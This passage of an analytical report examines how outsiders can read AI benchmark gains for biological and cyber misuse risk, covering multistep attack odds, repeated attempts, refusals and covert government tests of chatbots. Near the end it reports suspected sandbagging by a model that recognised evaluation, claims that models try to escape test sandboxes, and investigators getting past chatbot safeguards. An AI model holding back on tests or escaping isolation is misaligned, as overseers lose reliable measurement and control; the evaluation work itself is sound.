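| Developer B, old model | 64 | 14 | 0 | 78 |
| Developer B, new model | 70 | 14 | 0 | 84 |

Two developers can report the same six-point gain for different reasons. Developer A's model can now do six hard tasks that its predecessor couldn't, while Developer B's has stopped making mistakes on easy ones. The first gain matters more for misuse risk, especially if the hard tasks resemble the difficult parts of making a weapon.

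In a RAND study, Ellison and colleagues found that recent biology gains were concentrated in difficult tasks. They applied item response theory to the tasks and used a taxonomy to interpret the results.

Item response theory measures how much each task contributes to an estimate of a model's ability. In the standard version, the information from a task is a² × p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving it and a is how steeply that chance rises with ability. For a task the model solves half the time, p(1 − p) is 0.25. For one it solves 99% of the time, it is 0.0099, about 25 times less. Tasks that every leading model solves, or that none can solve, therefore contribute almost nothing to a comparison of those models.

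Ellison and colleagues call the biology tasks that still separate the models a "discriminating frontier". Their finding about difficult tasks makes biology more like Developer A's case than Developer B's, and it means that a small rise in an overall score could hide a much larger rise on the tasks that matter. Developer A's six-point gain came from a rise from 40% to 70% on the 20 hard tasks. However, the link between the difficult biology tasks and real-world risk is a theory based on what the tasks involve, and Ellison and colleagues did not observe anyone using the models to cause harm.

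Looking only at the informative tasks can make a real gain easier to detect. By the formula used earlier, Developer A's gain is 1.1 standard errors on the full benchmark and 2.0 on the hard tasks alone, even though there are only 20 of them. But an analyst has to choose the hard tasks before seeing the new model's results, or they may be tempted to pick the tasks on which the model happened to improve.

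Other work also suggests that a small share of questions can provide most of the information. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* analysed 192 language models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, and could predict the models' performance from 1–3% of the questions. A single benchmark may mix questions that measure different things. WildJailbreak, for example, combines harmful prompts with harmless ones that check whether a model refuses too much. The research institute Ai2 found that results on the harmful prompts correlate with safety and those on the harmless prompts correlate more with general reasoning, so a rise in the average could come from either.

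*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) recommends using item response theory to find out whether an improvement is broad or limited to a narrow group of problems. This analysis needs each model's result on each question, but a table like Heron 2's gives only totals.

### Small gains in long tasks

A serious attack takes many steps, so a small improvement at each step can greatly raise a model's chance of completing it. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as in the AI Security Institute's simulated network The Last Ones, and the model must get every one right. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the attack with probability 0.9³² = 3.4%. Raising the success rate at each step by five points, to 95%, raises that probability to 0.95³² = 19.4%, more than five times as high.

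The same five points make no practical difference at a lower level. A model whose success rate on each step rises from 50% to 55% still completes the attack only about once in 200 million attempts. Near 100%, even two points matter. Two checkpoints of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three and six of ten attempts. If the steps were independent, those results would correspond to success rates of 96.3% and 98.4% on each step.

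Real steps are rarely independent, and a model can often try again after a failure. The next table shows how much this changes the result.

| Assumption | 90% a step | 95% a step |
|---|---|---|
| Independent steps, no second tries | 3.4% | 19.4% |
| The model notices half its failures and retries each once | 16% | 43% |
| The model notices every failure and retries each once | 72% | 92% |
| No second tries, but some targets are much easier than others | 26% | 39% |

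With one retry per step and perfect detection of failures, the weaker model's success rate on each step rises to 1 − 0.1² = 99%, and it completes the attack far more often than the stronger model does without retries. An outsider who knows only the success rate on single steps could therefore badly misjudge how often a model completes the attack. When both models can retry, the stronger model's completion rate falls from more than five times the weaker model's to about 1.3 times. But a retry helps only if the model notices its mistake and the mistake hasn't already ended the attempt, for example by setting off an alarm.

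In the last row, step outcomes are correlated because some targets are harder than others. The weaker model succeeds at 98% of steps on half of the targets and 82% on the other half, an average of 90%. It usually completes the attack on an easy target and almost never on a hard one. The stronger model succeeds at 99% and 91% of steps, an average of 95%. This five-point gain multiplies the success rate for the whole attack by only 1.5.

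One very difficult step can limit how often a model completes an entire attack. If a model succeeds at 31 steps every time and at the last one 5% of the time, it completes the attack 5% of the time. Raising its average success rate across all the steps would not help unless it improved at that step too. Such a step may have kept Opus 4.6 from ever finishing The Last Ones.

Some tests now record how far along a chain of steps a model gets. *BixBench3* sorts its 138 outputs by how many steps of analysis separate them from the raw data. Fifty-six are one step away, such as a table of how often each gene was read, 44 are two steps away, such as a comparison of gene activity between groups, and 38 are three or more. A mistake in an early table can spoil everything that builds on it. If a new model gained mainly on the longest chains, that would suggest it had become more reliable over many steps,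 even if its overall score had barely changed.

### Large gains that reveal little

A big gain can also come from something other than a better model, most clearly when the model has seen the questions. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the kind of problems on a test, and its successor is no better but has memorised the answers to a quarter of the test. The successor scores 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 60% = 70%. That ten-point gain would disappear on new questions. Training on similar questions is a less clear case, because the model may learn a real skill that is narrower than the benchmark's name suggests.

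Some testers keep their questions private. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI built with the US government's testing centre. The best of roughly 30 models got about 67% right. Max Fenkell of Scale said that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, and that the new test had to be something they had never seen. A gain of a few points on such a test is better evidence of improved capability than the same gain on a test that has been online for years.

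Tools can raise a score just as much. In Mahajan's table, they add 16 points to GPT-5.4 Pro's score on Humanity's Last Exam, 13 to Opus 4.6's and only 7 to Gemini 3.1 Pro's. This moves GPT-5.4 Pro from slightly behind Gemini to well ahead of it, though we can't tell how much of the change comes from skill at using tools and how much from the set-up. The software around a model can make an even larger difference. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar puzzle environments, with the benchmark's neutral software and 99.9% with specialised software. Someone who compared the 99.9% with an older model's score on the neutral software would credit the new model with 37 points that came from the software.

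A drop in refusals can have the same effect. If a model declined a fifth of the questions on a virology test and its successor answers all of them, the score may rise by ten points or more even if the successor knows no more than the earlier model did.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, by 6.2 on OpenAI's own test of long projects, and by 9 on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work. OpenAI also claims a lead of 5.5 points over Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) explains that Astra's score covers all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model. If Fable averaged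 50% on the 113, its score on the full set could be anywhere from 46% to 54%, and Astra's lead could be anywhere from under two points to more than nine.

An outsider would probably have predicted a modest improvement in biology from gains like these. But according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the system card, scores fell slightly on the tests for OpenAI's High threshold and rose a little overall on the harder tests for the Critical threshold.

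The fall matters little for the decision about safeguards, because OpenAI already rates the model High in biology and a drop of a few points on tests of this size could be noise. The rise is more interesting because it came on the harder tests, which have more room to show a new ability, and it agrees with RAND's finding that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks. But it is also small and could be noise. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* also reports no large biology gains in the previous step, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. It mentions that OpenAI is replacing two of its tests for the Critical threshold, which will make it harder to add up small gains from one model to the next.

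Outside testers disagreed about GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Mowshowitz, Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found some improvements and some declines, and two leading experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. He thinks the model sensed it was being tested and held back. This is possible because OpenAI found more signs that the model recognises evaluations than it had found in GPT-6 Astra. But testers who use different questions could also get different results without the model holding back, for the same reasons that two benchmarks can disagree about any model. OpenAI does not seem to have taken the nearly flat scores as a sign that the next threshold is far off, since it says in the card that it is beginning to prepare for a model that crosses the Critical threshold in biology.

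## How much can a system gain without a new model?

The comparisons so far have mostly been between one model and its successor, but a system can also improve without a new model. Users or testers can let the model work for longer, run it many times and keep the best result, or give it better tools. The developer can train it further and keep selling it under the same name. An outsider who waits for a new model name before revising an estimate will miss these gains.

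### Repeated attempts

If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 20% and k = 16, that is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%.

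| Success rate per attempt | 5 attempts | 16 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 15% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 56% | 99% |
| 20% | 67% | 97% | almost 100% |

The formula overestimates the success rate when p is an average over tasks of different difficulty. Suppose a model always solves a fifth of the tasks on a test and never solves the rest. Its average is also 20%, but it still solves only 20% of the tasks when given 16 attempts at each.

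Real results lie between these extremes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes AISI's results on expert-level cyber tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded 66.7% of the time on a single attempt and solved 90.5% of the tasks within five attempts. GPT-5.4's rates were 52.4% and 71.4%. If every task had been equally hard, five attempts would have solved 99.6% of them for GPT-5.5 and 97.6% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 with five attempts scored higher than GPT-5.5 with one, but the margins of error are wide enough that the difference could be due to chance.

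Some published scores already include repeated attempts. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a model passes a simulated network attack if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would pass more often than not, and its result would look the same as that of a model that never fails. When the success rate is this low, chance can also change the result. OpenAI reported in its GPT-5 card that an earlier system, ChatGPT agent, failed one scenario in all 16 trials, then solved it once in a longer series of 30. A system with a true success rate of one in 30 would fail all 16 trials 58% of the time.

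### When an attacker can use them

Repeated attempts are most useful when success is easy to check. An attacker who wants to exploit a flaw in a common program can install a copy and test each attempt on it. Attempts can also be cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular, reports an average cost of about $10 for a long attempt and a maximum below $60. At $10 an attempt and a 20% success rate, each success costs $50 on average. At a 1% success rate, it costs $1,000, which many criminals could afford.

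Most of the benefit of making many attempts disappears when the attacker can't tell which one succeeded. Suppose a model produces 16 answers, each with a 20% chance of being right, and the attacker picks at random from those that pass a check that never rejects a right answer but lets some wrong ones through.

| Wrong answers that pass the check | Chance that the chosen answer is right |
|---|---|
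| none | 97% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 50% | 33% |
| all | 20% |

More attempts would hardly improve the last three figures, because they add wrong answers that pass as well as right ones.

A failed attempt can also prevent later ones. Suppose each attack on a live network has a 20% chance of success, and each failure has a 30% chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 45%. OpenAI scores one of its cyber benchmarks, on flaws in web applications, by the success rate of single attempts because it reasons that a consistent model may be better at evading defences that look for attacks at scale.

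Biology usually offers fewer easy ways to check an answer, so a novice with 16 versions of a laboratory protocol may have to test them all by experiment. OpenAI notes that biological experiments are costly and that errors compound across steps. It therefore set its level of concern at 50% correct answers on a test of identifying the protein that binds to a target, a much stricter standard than one success in 16. Some design work is an exception because software can score thousands of candidate DNA sequences, although those scores only predict what will happen in a cell.

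### Larger budgets in cyber tests

A model can also use extra computing power within a single attempt to explore further, check its work and recover from mistakes. Testers usually measure this computing power in tokens, the words or parts of words that a model processes.

Results on AISI's simulated network The Last Ones show how much the token limit can matter. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed the attack three times in ten with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. But according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model the institute tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million. With a limit of 10 million, Mythos Preview would therefore have completed no attacks, the same as every weaker model. Its performance was still improving at 100 million, so three in ten probably underestimates what it could do.

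About 8% of AISI's shorter cyber tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an illustration, it suggests that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. At that rate, reaching 60% would take about 2.4 billion tokens. A larger budget can therefore move a model past a threshold, but each further gain of the same size takes many more tokens than the last.

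The token budget also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI found that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cyber task that the best current models complete 80% of the time from roughly two hours of expert work to 14 hours. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. AISI's earlier estimate that task length doubled every 4.7 months used the lower limit, so its closeness to METR's figure for software tasks may be partly a coincidence resulting from that choice.

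A longer time limit can raise a score nearly as much as a new model. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the success rate on the exploit test ExploitGym rises from 15.1% for GPT-5.5 to 24.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol with a two-hour limit, and to 33.7% for Sol with six hours. The new model added 9.8 points and the extra four hours added 8.8. Running four copies of Sol in parallel added less on SEC-Bench Pro, another exploit test, raising the score from 71.2% to 74.3%.

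More computing power does not remove every obstacle. OpenAI let GPT-5.5 search for flaws in widely used, well-protected software for days, following many lines of investigation at once. The model found promising leads but never produced a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI concluded that the main problem was the model's judgement about which leads to pursue and how to develop them, rather than how widely it searched. Outside cybersecurity, AISI found large gains in programming and mathematics, but on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing power helps most where a model can check its own work, which is also where an attacker can best use repeated attempts.

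### Better tools and later training

A model can't make good use of a large budget if it loses track of what it has done. Models can process only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI added a tool for its long tests that compresses the earlier history. AISI could not say precisely how much of the gain came from such software rather than from the models. Old test results therefore become outdated as software improves. If someone later writes better software for a model that scored poorly, the model will be more dangerous than its system card suggests.

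Further training can have the same effect. AISI concludes from the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview that a notable jump does not always require a new release. But an apparent jump may not come from training. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives AISI's result on The Last Ones as one in ten, while AISI later reported three in ten. The difference could be due to a changed checkpoint, a changed set-up, or luck.

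OpenAI took later training into account when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It treated the model as High capability, mainly to be ready for future updates, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Further training does not always raise scores. In SecureBio's tests, a version of GPT-5 trained to be helpful without the usual refusals scored 37.7% on the virology test VCT, compared with 41.4% for the ordinary version.

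### The dispute over GPT-5.4 Pro

A public dispute arose in March 2026 over whether a more powerful setting needs its own tests. OpenAI's 5 March system card covered GPT-5.4 Thinking but not GPT-5.4 Pro. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Parv Mahajan and his co-author used the public benchmark scores discussed earlier to argue that Pro was probably the best in the world at several tasks relevant to misuse, including biological research and orchestrating cyberattacks. They found no published safety tests of Pro, and said they would bet significant money that OpenAI had not tested Pro's safety as thoroughly as Thinking's.

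They had noticed the gap by accident. While evaluating another model, they used Claude Opus 4.6 to run LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, and it mistakenly tested GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, at a cost of $6,000. Pro scored 78.3% on the questions about figures without tools, which was comparable to Opus 4.6 with tools. When they looked for an official result, they found that GPT-5.2 Pro had no system card either. OpenAI had released it on 11 December 2025, and they thought no model clearly surpassed it until Opus 4.6 was released on 5 February. Their median guess was that the leading system for dual-use biology (work with both peaceful and harmful uses) had been on sale for at least two months without published safety tests. A test of reading figures is limited evidence for that guess, though the score did show that Pro could be considerably better than Thinking.

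A commenter replied that Pro appeared to be the same model, with software that collects several lines of reasoning and selects the best. On this view, tests of the underlying model already cover Pro. OpenAI had taken a similar position on o3-pro in 2025, when it referred readers to the card for o3. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI called the base model's results "strong proxies" for GPT-5 Pro's and did not repeat most of the safety tests.

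But OpenAI had made an exception for GPT-5 Pro, running its biological evaluations on that system too because GPT-5 was near the High threshold in biology and parallel computing could raise its scores further. Mahajan cited this exception and noted that outsiders could not verify whether GPT-5.4 Pro should have been tested too, or whether OpenAI had tested it privately.

The two researchers corrected their post. They had written that nobody seemed to have raised the problem before, but critics had already complained about o3-pro and GPT-5. They also accepted that Pro was probably not a separate model and that the leading "system" was a more accurate description. They kept their recommendations, since a person planning harm can use the whole system. They thought it "highly unlikely" that GPT-5.4 Pro posed catastrophic risks, but largely because it came with OpenAI's filters, so their judgement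 leaves open how capable the system was.

The reply is right that Pro was not entirely untested, but it justifies skipping further tests only if the original tests gave the base model an advantage similar to Pro's. GPT-5.4's cyber tests partly did, because OpenAI gave credit for one success in many attempts. OpenAI described no such allowance for the biology tests, so Pro's ability to choose among several answers could matter more there.

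### What parallel computing did in biology

The next system card provided some of the missing evidence. In April 2026, OpenAI confirmed that GPT-5.5 Pro was the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with more parallel computing. OpenAI still treated the base model's results as strong proxies for Pro's, but tested Pro separately where the extra computing could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed.

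On a set of biochemistry tasks, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 30.97%, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.26%. The new model added 1.35 points and the Pro setting added another 6.94, about five times as much. OpenAI had decided in advance that a 30% jump between models would call for further investigation, and it measured the jump in percentage points. Pro's total gain of 8.29 points was far below that threshold, but as a proportion of GPT-5.4's score it was 27%, which is close to 30%. The tasks test general biochemistry, which OpenAI regards as correlated with biological risk but not as contributing to it directly.

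The questions in a second test were closer to misuse and covered the practical knowledge needed at each stage of making a biological threat. Without credit for refusals, GPT-5.5 scored below the experts' consensus score of 80%, while Pro scored 81.67%. The margin is too small to show that Pro was better than the experts, and OpenAI already treated both versions as High capability. But a reader who had only the base model's result would have placed the system below the expert score, when Pro scored above it.

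The same thing could happen to Heron 1, which scored 50% on its virology test against a relevant threshold of 52%. If that score came from the ordinary setting and a Pro setting added seven points, as it did in biochemistry, Heron 1 would have reached 57% and crossed the threshold before Heron 2 existed.

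## What can outsiders measure after a release?

Once Heron 2 is on sale, anyone with an account, some money and access to the virology test can try to measure its missing score instead of predicting it. Nonprofits, security companies and government bodies test real models this way, and some also test models before release under agreements with developers.

### What SecureBio measures

SecureBio publishes the widest set of biology results. Its public dashboard covers models from nine companies over more than three years and includes more than a dozen measures. SecureBio runs each test with the same settings for every model, so a reader can compare two developers' models knowing that neither had better tools. The dashboard also covers safeguards, including how well a model distinguishes dangerous biology requests from harmless ones.

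SecureBio's main test is VCT, which covers virology. In 2025, according to the forum post *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. In April 2026 an early version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio gives that score a margin of 0.3 points. The margin presumably reflects only the variation between runs of the same questions, which SecureBio repeated at least ten times, and not the much larger error from having so few questions.

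*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests what models can do with software tools rather than what they know. Eight models attempted three tasks, each of which could be a step towards obtaining a dangerous DNA sequence. For comparison, biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience spent 175 hours on the same tasks. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and exclude attempts the model refused.

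| Task | Experts' average | Models' scores | Models that refused at least half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments that join into a longer sequence | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 | 3 of 8 |
| Getting fragments past gene-synthesis companies' screening | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 | 4 of 8 |
| Programming a laboratory robot to join fragments | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 | none |

Every model that gave enough answers beat the median expert, but not always by much. Claude Sonnet 4 did better than only 54% of the experts on the screening task. Liu and colleagues think this task was hardest for the models because there is no published protocol for them to rely on.

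The experts could probably have done better. They had to write Python programs, and some of their mistakes were in the code. Biologists normally design DNA fragments with dedicated software or by hand. But the experts' instructions contained more hints than the models' did. Each task also had only 9 to 13 expert results, so the averages are rough.

The team also checked one skill in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote instructions for a robot to assemble DNA from a standard commercial kit, and all three attempts worked. This is encouraging evidence that the computer test measures a real skill, but a model that succeeded only 40% of the time would still succeed three times in a row about 6% of the time. SecureBio warns in *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* that the results don't show that AI has definitively made bioweapons easier to develop, because many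 other barriers remain untested.

### When a low score is a refusal

Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.96 on fragment design and refused nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a later model, refused half of its attempts and scored 0.70 on the rest. Counting refusals as zeros would have lowered its score to 0.35. Much of the drop could come from safeguards, but someone who saw only the scores might conclude that Anthropic's models had become much worse at molecular biology.

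Refusals are most common on the tests that matter most. GPT-5.4 refused 10% of attempts at the robot task, 28% at fragment design and all of them at the screening task. On SecureBio's test of laboratory work with especially worrying human pathogens, it refused 35%. An outsider can therefore measure GPT-5.4's ordinary laboratory skills fairly well but can hardly measure its ability to get past screening.

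Leaving out the refused questions helps only if the model would have done equally well on them. Without that assumption, the most an outsider can do is calculate a range. If a model refuses a share r of the questions and gets a share a of the others right, then

a(1 − r) ≤ score without refusals ≤ a(1 − r) + r

If a model refuses some questions, the lower limit on its score assumes it would have failed them all, and the upper limit assumes it would have got them all right. On SecureBio's test of rare expert knowledge, GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% on the questions it answered but refused about 16%, so its range is 48% to 64%. The early GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% and refused 4.9%, which gives 51% to 55%. These ranges overlap, so either model could be the better one. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the pathogen test, so its range is more than 90 points wide and its score is practically useless.

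The same problem could leave it unclear whether Heron 2 reaches the 52% threshold. Suppose it refuses 10% of the virology questions and gets 55% of the rest right. If it had answered every question, it would have scored between 49.5% and 59.5%, a range that includes the threshold.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. SecureBio found that the early GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then gave part of the solution. In one protein-design task, it included a refusal in every run but still earned points. Scoring those answers as zero would have understated both the model's knowledge and the help a user could get from it.

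Evaluators can reduce the problem by asking about related but harmless material. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, had no access to models without safeguards, so they used chemistry questions that were unlikely to trigger a refusal. GPT-4o and o1 got 70–75% right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. They then turned the questions into plainly dangerous requests. GPT-4o complied with half of them and the other three models with fewer than 15%. Together, the two tests show that o1 and GPT-4o had similar knowledge but very different safeguards. VCT also leaves out overtly hazardous material, and the early GPT-5.5 refused none of its questions. However, harmless questions may not test the specialised knowledge an attacker would need.

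### Models that anyone can download

Outsiders can run open-weight models on their own computers without the provider's filters, and can keep a fixed copy so the developer can't change the model during a test. The model may still refuse because of its training, but this seems to be less of an obstacle. On ABC-Bench, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 never refused, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 refused about 1% of the time on two tasks.

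In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared two Chinese models with earlier closed ones. The comparison used 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and longer attacks on simulated networks.

| Model | Short tasks | Simulated networks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | similar to the best models released 4 months earlier | similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
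| DeepSeek V4-Pro | similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI summarised this as a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. That range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the main simulated network than a seven-month-old model that was itself behind the cyber frontier. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few networks to test on. It also says the gap doesn't predict whether open-weight models will soon repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

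Other testers reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the American testing centre CAISI, also put the model's cyber ability close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* placed it in a similar range but found it less reliable. GLM-5.2 solved none of the challenges in Irregular's two sets of long tasks, though it often completed the early stages. Z.ai itself had reported no cyber benchmark results for the model.

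AISI warned against inferring other abilities from its cyber results. CAISI's figures support that caution, since it found GLM-5.2 about six months behind in overall ability, and the gap varied greatly from test to test.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 95.5% | 96.4% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified, public) | 75.3% | 81.0% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 41.7% | 78.0% |

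The two models score almost the same on the mathematics test, where scores are close to the maximum, but far apart on PortBench. Both of the other tests involve programming, but CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private, so developers could not have trained on it. Measuring how far behind GLM-5.2 is in biology requires a biology test. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the French nonprofit SaferAI tested the model on cyber and biology tasks and found that it refused none of them and was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both areas.

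A fair comparison between open and closed models often needs a developer's help. CAISI tested the closed models' capabilities with their outer filters switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. With those filters on, a closed model may appear weaker than an open one only because it refuses more requests.

These measurements quickly go out of date. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find software vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed the release of the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Such a delay matters because nobody can recall weights once they are released. Outsiders' tests after a release can help defenders prepare, but they come too late to affect the release itself.

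### Small budgets and artificial tests

Unless a model has memorised the answers, most outside results are lower bounds on what it can do, even when it refuses no requests. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get their best performance. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt recommended by Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

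A well-funded attacker may get much more out of a model than an outside tester can. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that his company's agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Armadin used extra training and human expertise, which a tester with an ordinary customer account usually can't match. Slater has a commercial interest in this claim, but it fits the large gains AISI measured from better tools and bigger budgets.

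A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, which is harder to detect. If it deliberately does badly, as Zvi Mowshowitz suspected of GPT-6.2 Astra, it would look less capable than it is. If it refuses something it would do for a customer, its safeguards would look stronger than they are.

Many tests are easy to tell from ordinary use. In their published instructions for fragment design, Liu and colleagues tell the model that a machine will read its answer. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders. A model could recognise the tests from these features, though they don't show that any model did. Testers can look for signs of this in a model's written reasoning. That is easier with open-weight models, because developers of closed models often show outsiders only a summary of the reasoning. A model might also recognise a test without mentioning it. More realistic tests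 would help, but they are harder to run safely. Slater told Axios that models increasingly try to break out of the isolated environments used for testing.

### The covert tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates matters for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in conditions much closer to ordinary use, without telling the developers. According to MeriTalk, which covers government technology, the investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario involving an explosive device and two to one involving an attack on the electrical grid. GAO published the results on 18 November 2026, without the prompts or the methods it used to get past the safeguards.

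All four chatbots at first refused, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators got usable information from each in less than 12 hours. They combined it with outside sources and their own experience to make plans. After doing research and surveillance and consulting experts, GAO judged the plans largely viable. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* lists some mistakes, including inaccurate maps and an attack date that did not match the scheduled event.

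One success is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, and GAO's investigators succeeded in all four of their tests. If each attempt had an even chance of success, all four would succeed only about 6% of the time, so the safeguards probably would not stop most attempts by people this skilled and persistent. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports only one test per chatbot. That is far too few to rank them. If investigators would succeed with one chatbot half the time and with another 80% of the time, they would need about 18 trials of each for that difference to equal two standard errors, which could take up to 430 hours in total. GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use the results to compare platforms.

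The tests also don't show how much the chatbots helped. Anthropic questioned whether they gave any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside the investigation's scope. OpenAI objected that the report did not always separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own. The tests are therefore good evidence that a determined user could get past the safeguards but much weaker evidence about the models' underlying ability.

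By the time GAO published its results, the companies had newer models. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals and safer answers. Nobody outside the company had checked this, and replaying old requests doesn't show how the model would respond to an investigator who adapted to its refusals.

### A small team that tests new releases

In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Parv Mahajan and his co-author recommend that an existing organisation assign one to three people to test every major model released without a substantive system card. To get results sooner, the team would prepare the software in advance and run it as soon as the model was public. It would then publish a report on the potential for catastrophic misuse and signs of scheming or other misalignment.

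They suggest starting with VCT, ABC-Bench, EVM-Bench (which tests work on smart contract security) and Petri (an automated tool for examining how a model behaves). SecureBio already runs VCT and ABC-Bench for its dashboard, so the proposal would mainly add speed and a promise to cover every such release.

The tests themselves would probably not cost much, and salaries would probably be the largest expense. One attempt at a long cyber test costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to AISI's figures. Ten attempts with Opus 4.6 would therefore cost about $850. More powerful settings can cost far more, as Mahajan's accidental $6,000 test showed. Liu and colleagues paid their experts $200 for each completed task, or roughly $7,000 in total, but nobody has to repeat that for every new model. SecureBio's dashboard began with a grant of $18,550,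 according to Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Biological Capabilities Dashboard* (2025).

Refusals are a bigger obstacle than money. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused every attempt at ABC-Bench's screening task, so a quick test of a similar closed model might produce no result for the most worrying part. Providers might also suspend the team's accounts, as one did with a GAO investigator's account after testing ended. Models have already achieved perfect scores on two of ABC-Bench's three tasks, which leaves little room to detect further gains. The starting list also includes no long attacks on simulated networks, where AISI found some of the largest differences between models.

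Even with these gaps, the proposal seems worth funding. VCT alone would let an outsider measure Heron 2's virology score directly instead of relying on a prediction that could easily be seven points off, and the range would stay narrow if the model refused few questions. The team would learn most from open-weight models released without a system card, because it could test them without the provider's filters and keep the same copy to run better tests on later.

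## What can the public learn from tests whose results stay secret?

The team that Parv Mahajan and his co-author propose would have to test closed models as a customer, with the provider's filters on. Developers, contractors and governments can often test them before release with the filters off. Someone may already know Heron 2's virology score, but nobody is required to publish it.

"Secret testing" can mean that testers hide the questions but publish the scores, which makes the scores more trustworthy. It can also mean that they hide the results, so outsiders have to rely on indirect signs, such as a short official statement or a release limited to a few customers.

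### Secret questions with published scores

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers get into a model's training data. It is often accidental, because developers train on vast amounts of internet text, including discussions of benchmarks. Test makers guard against it by using held-out questions, which they keep off the internet.

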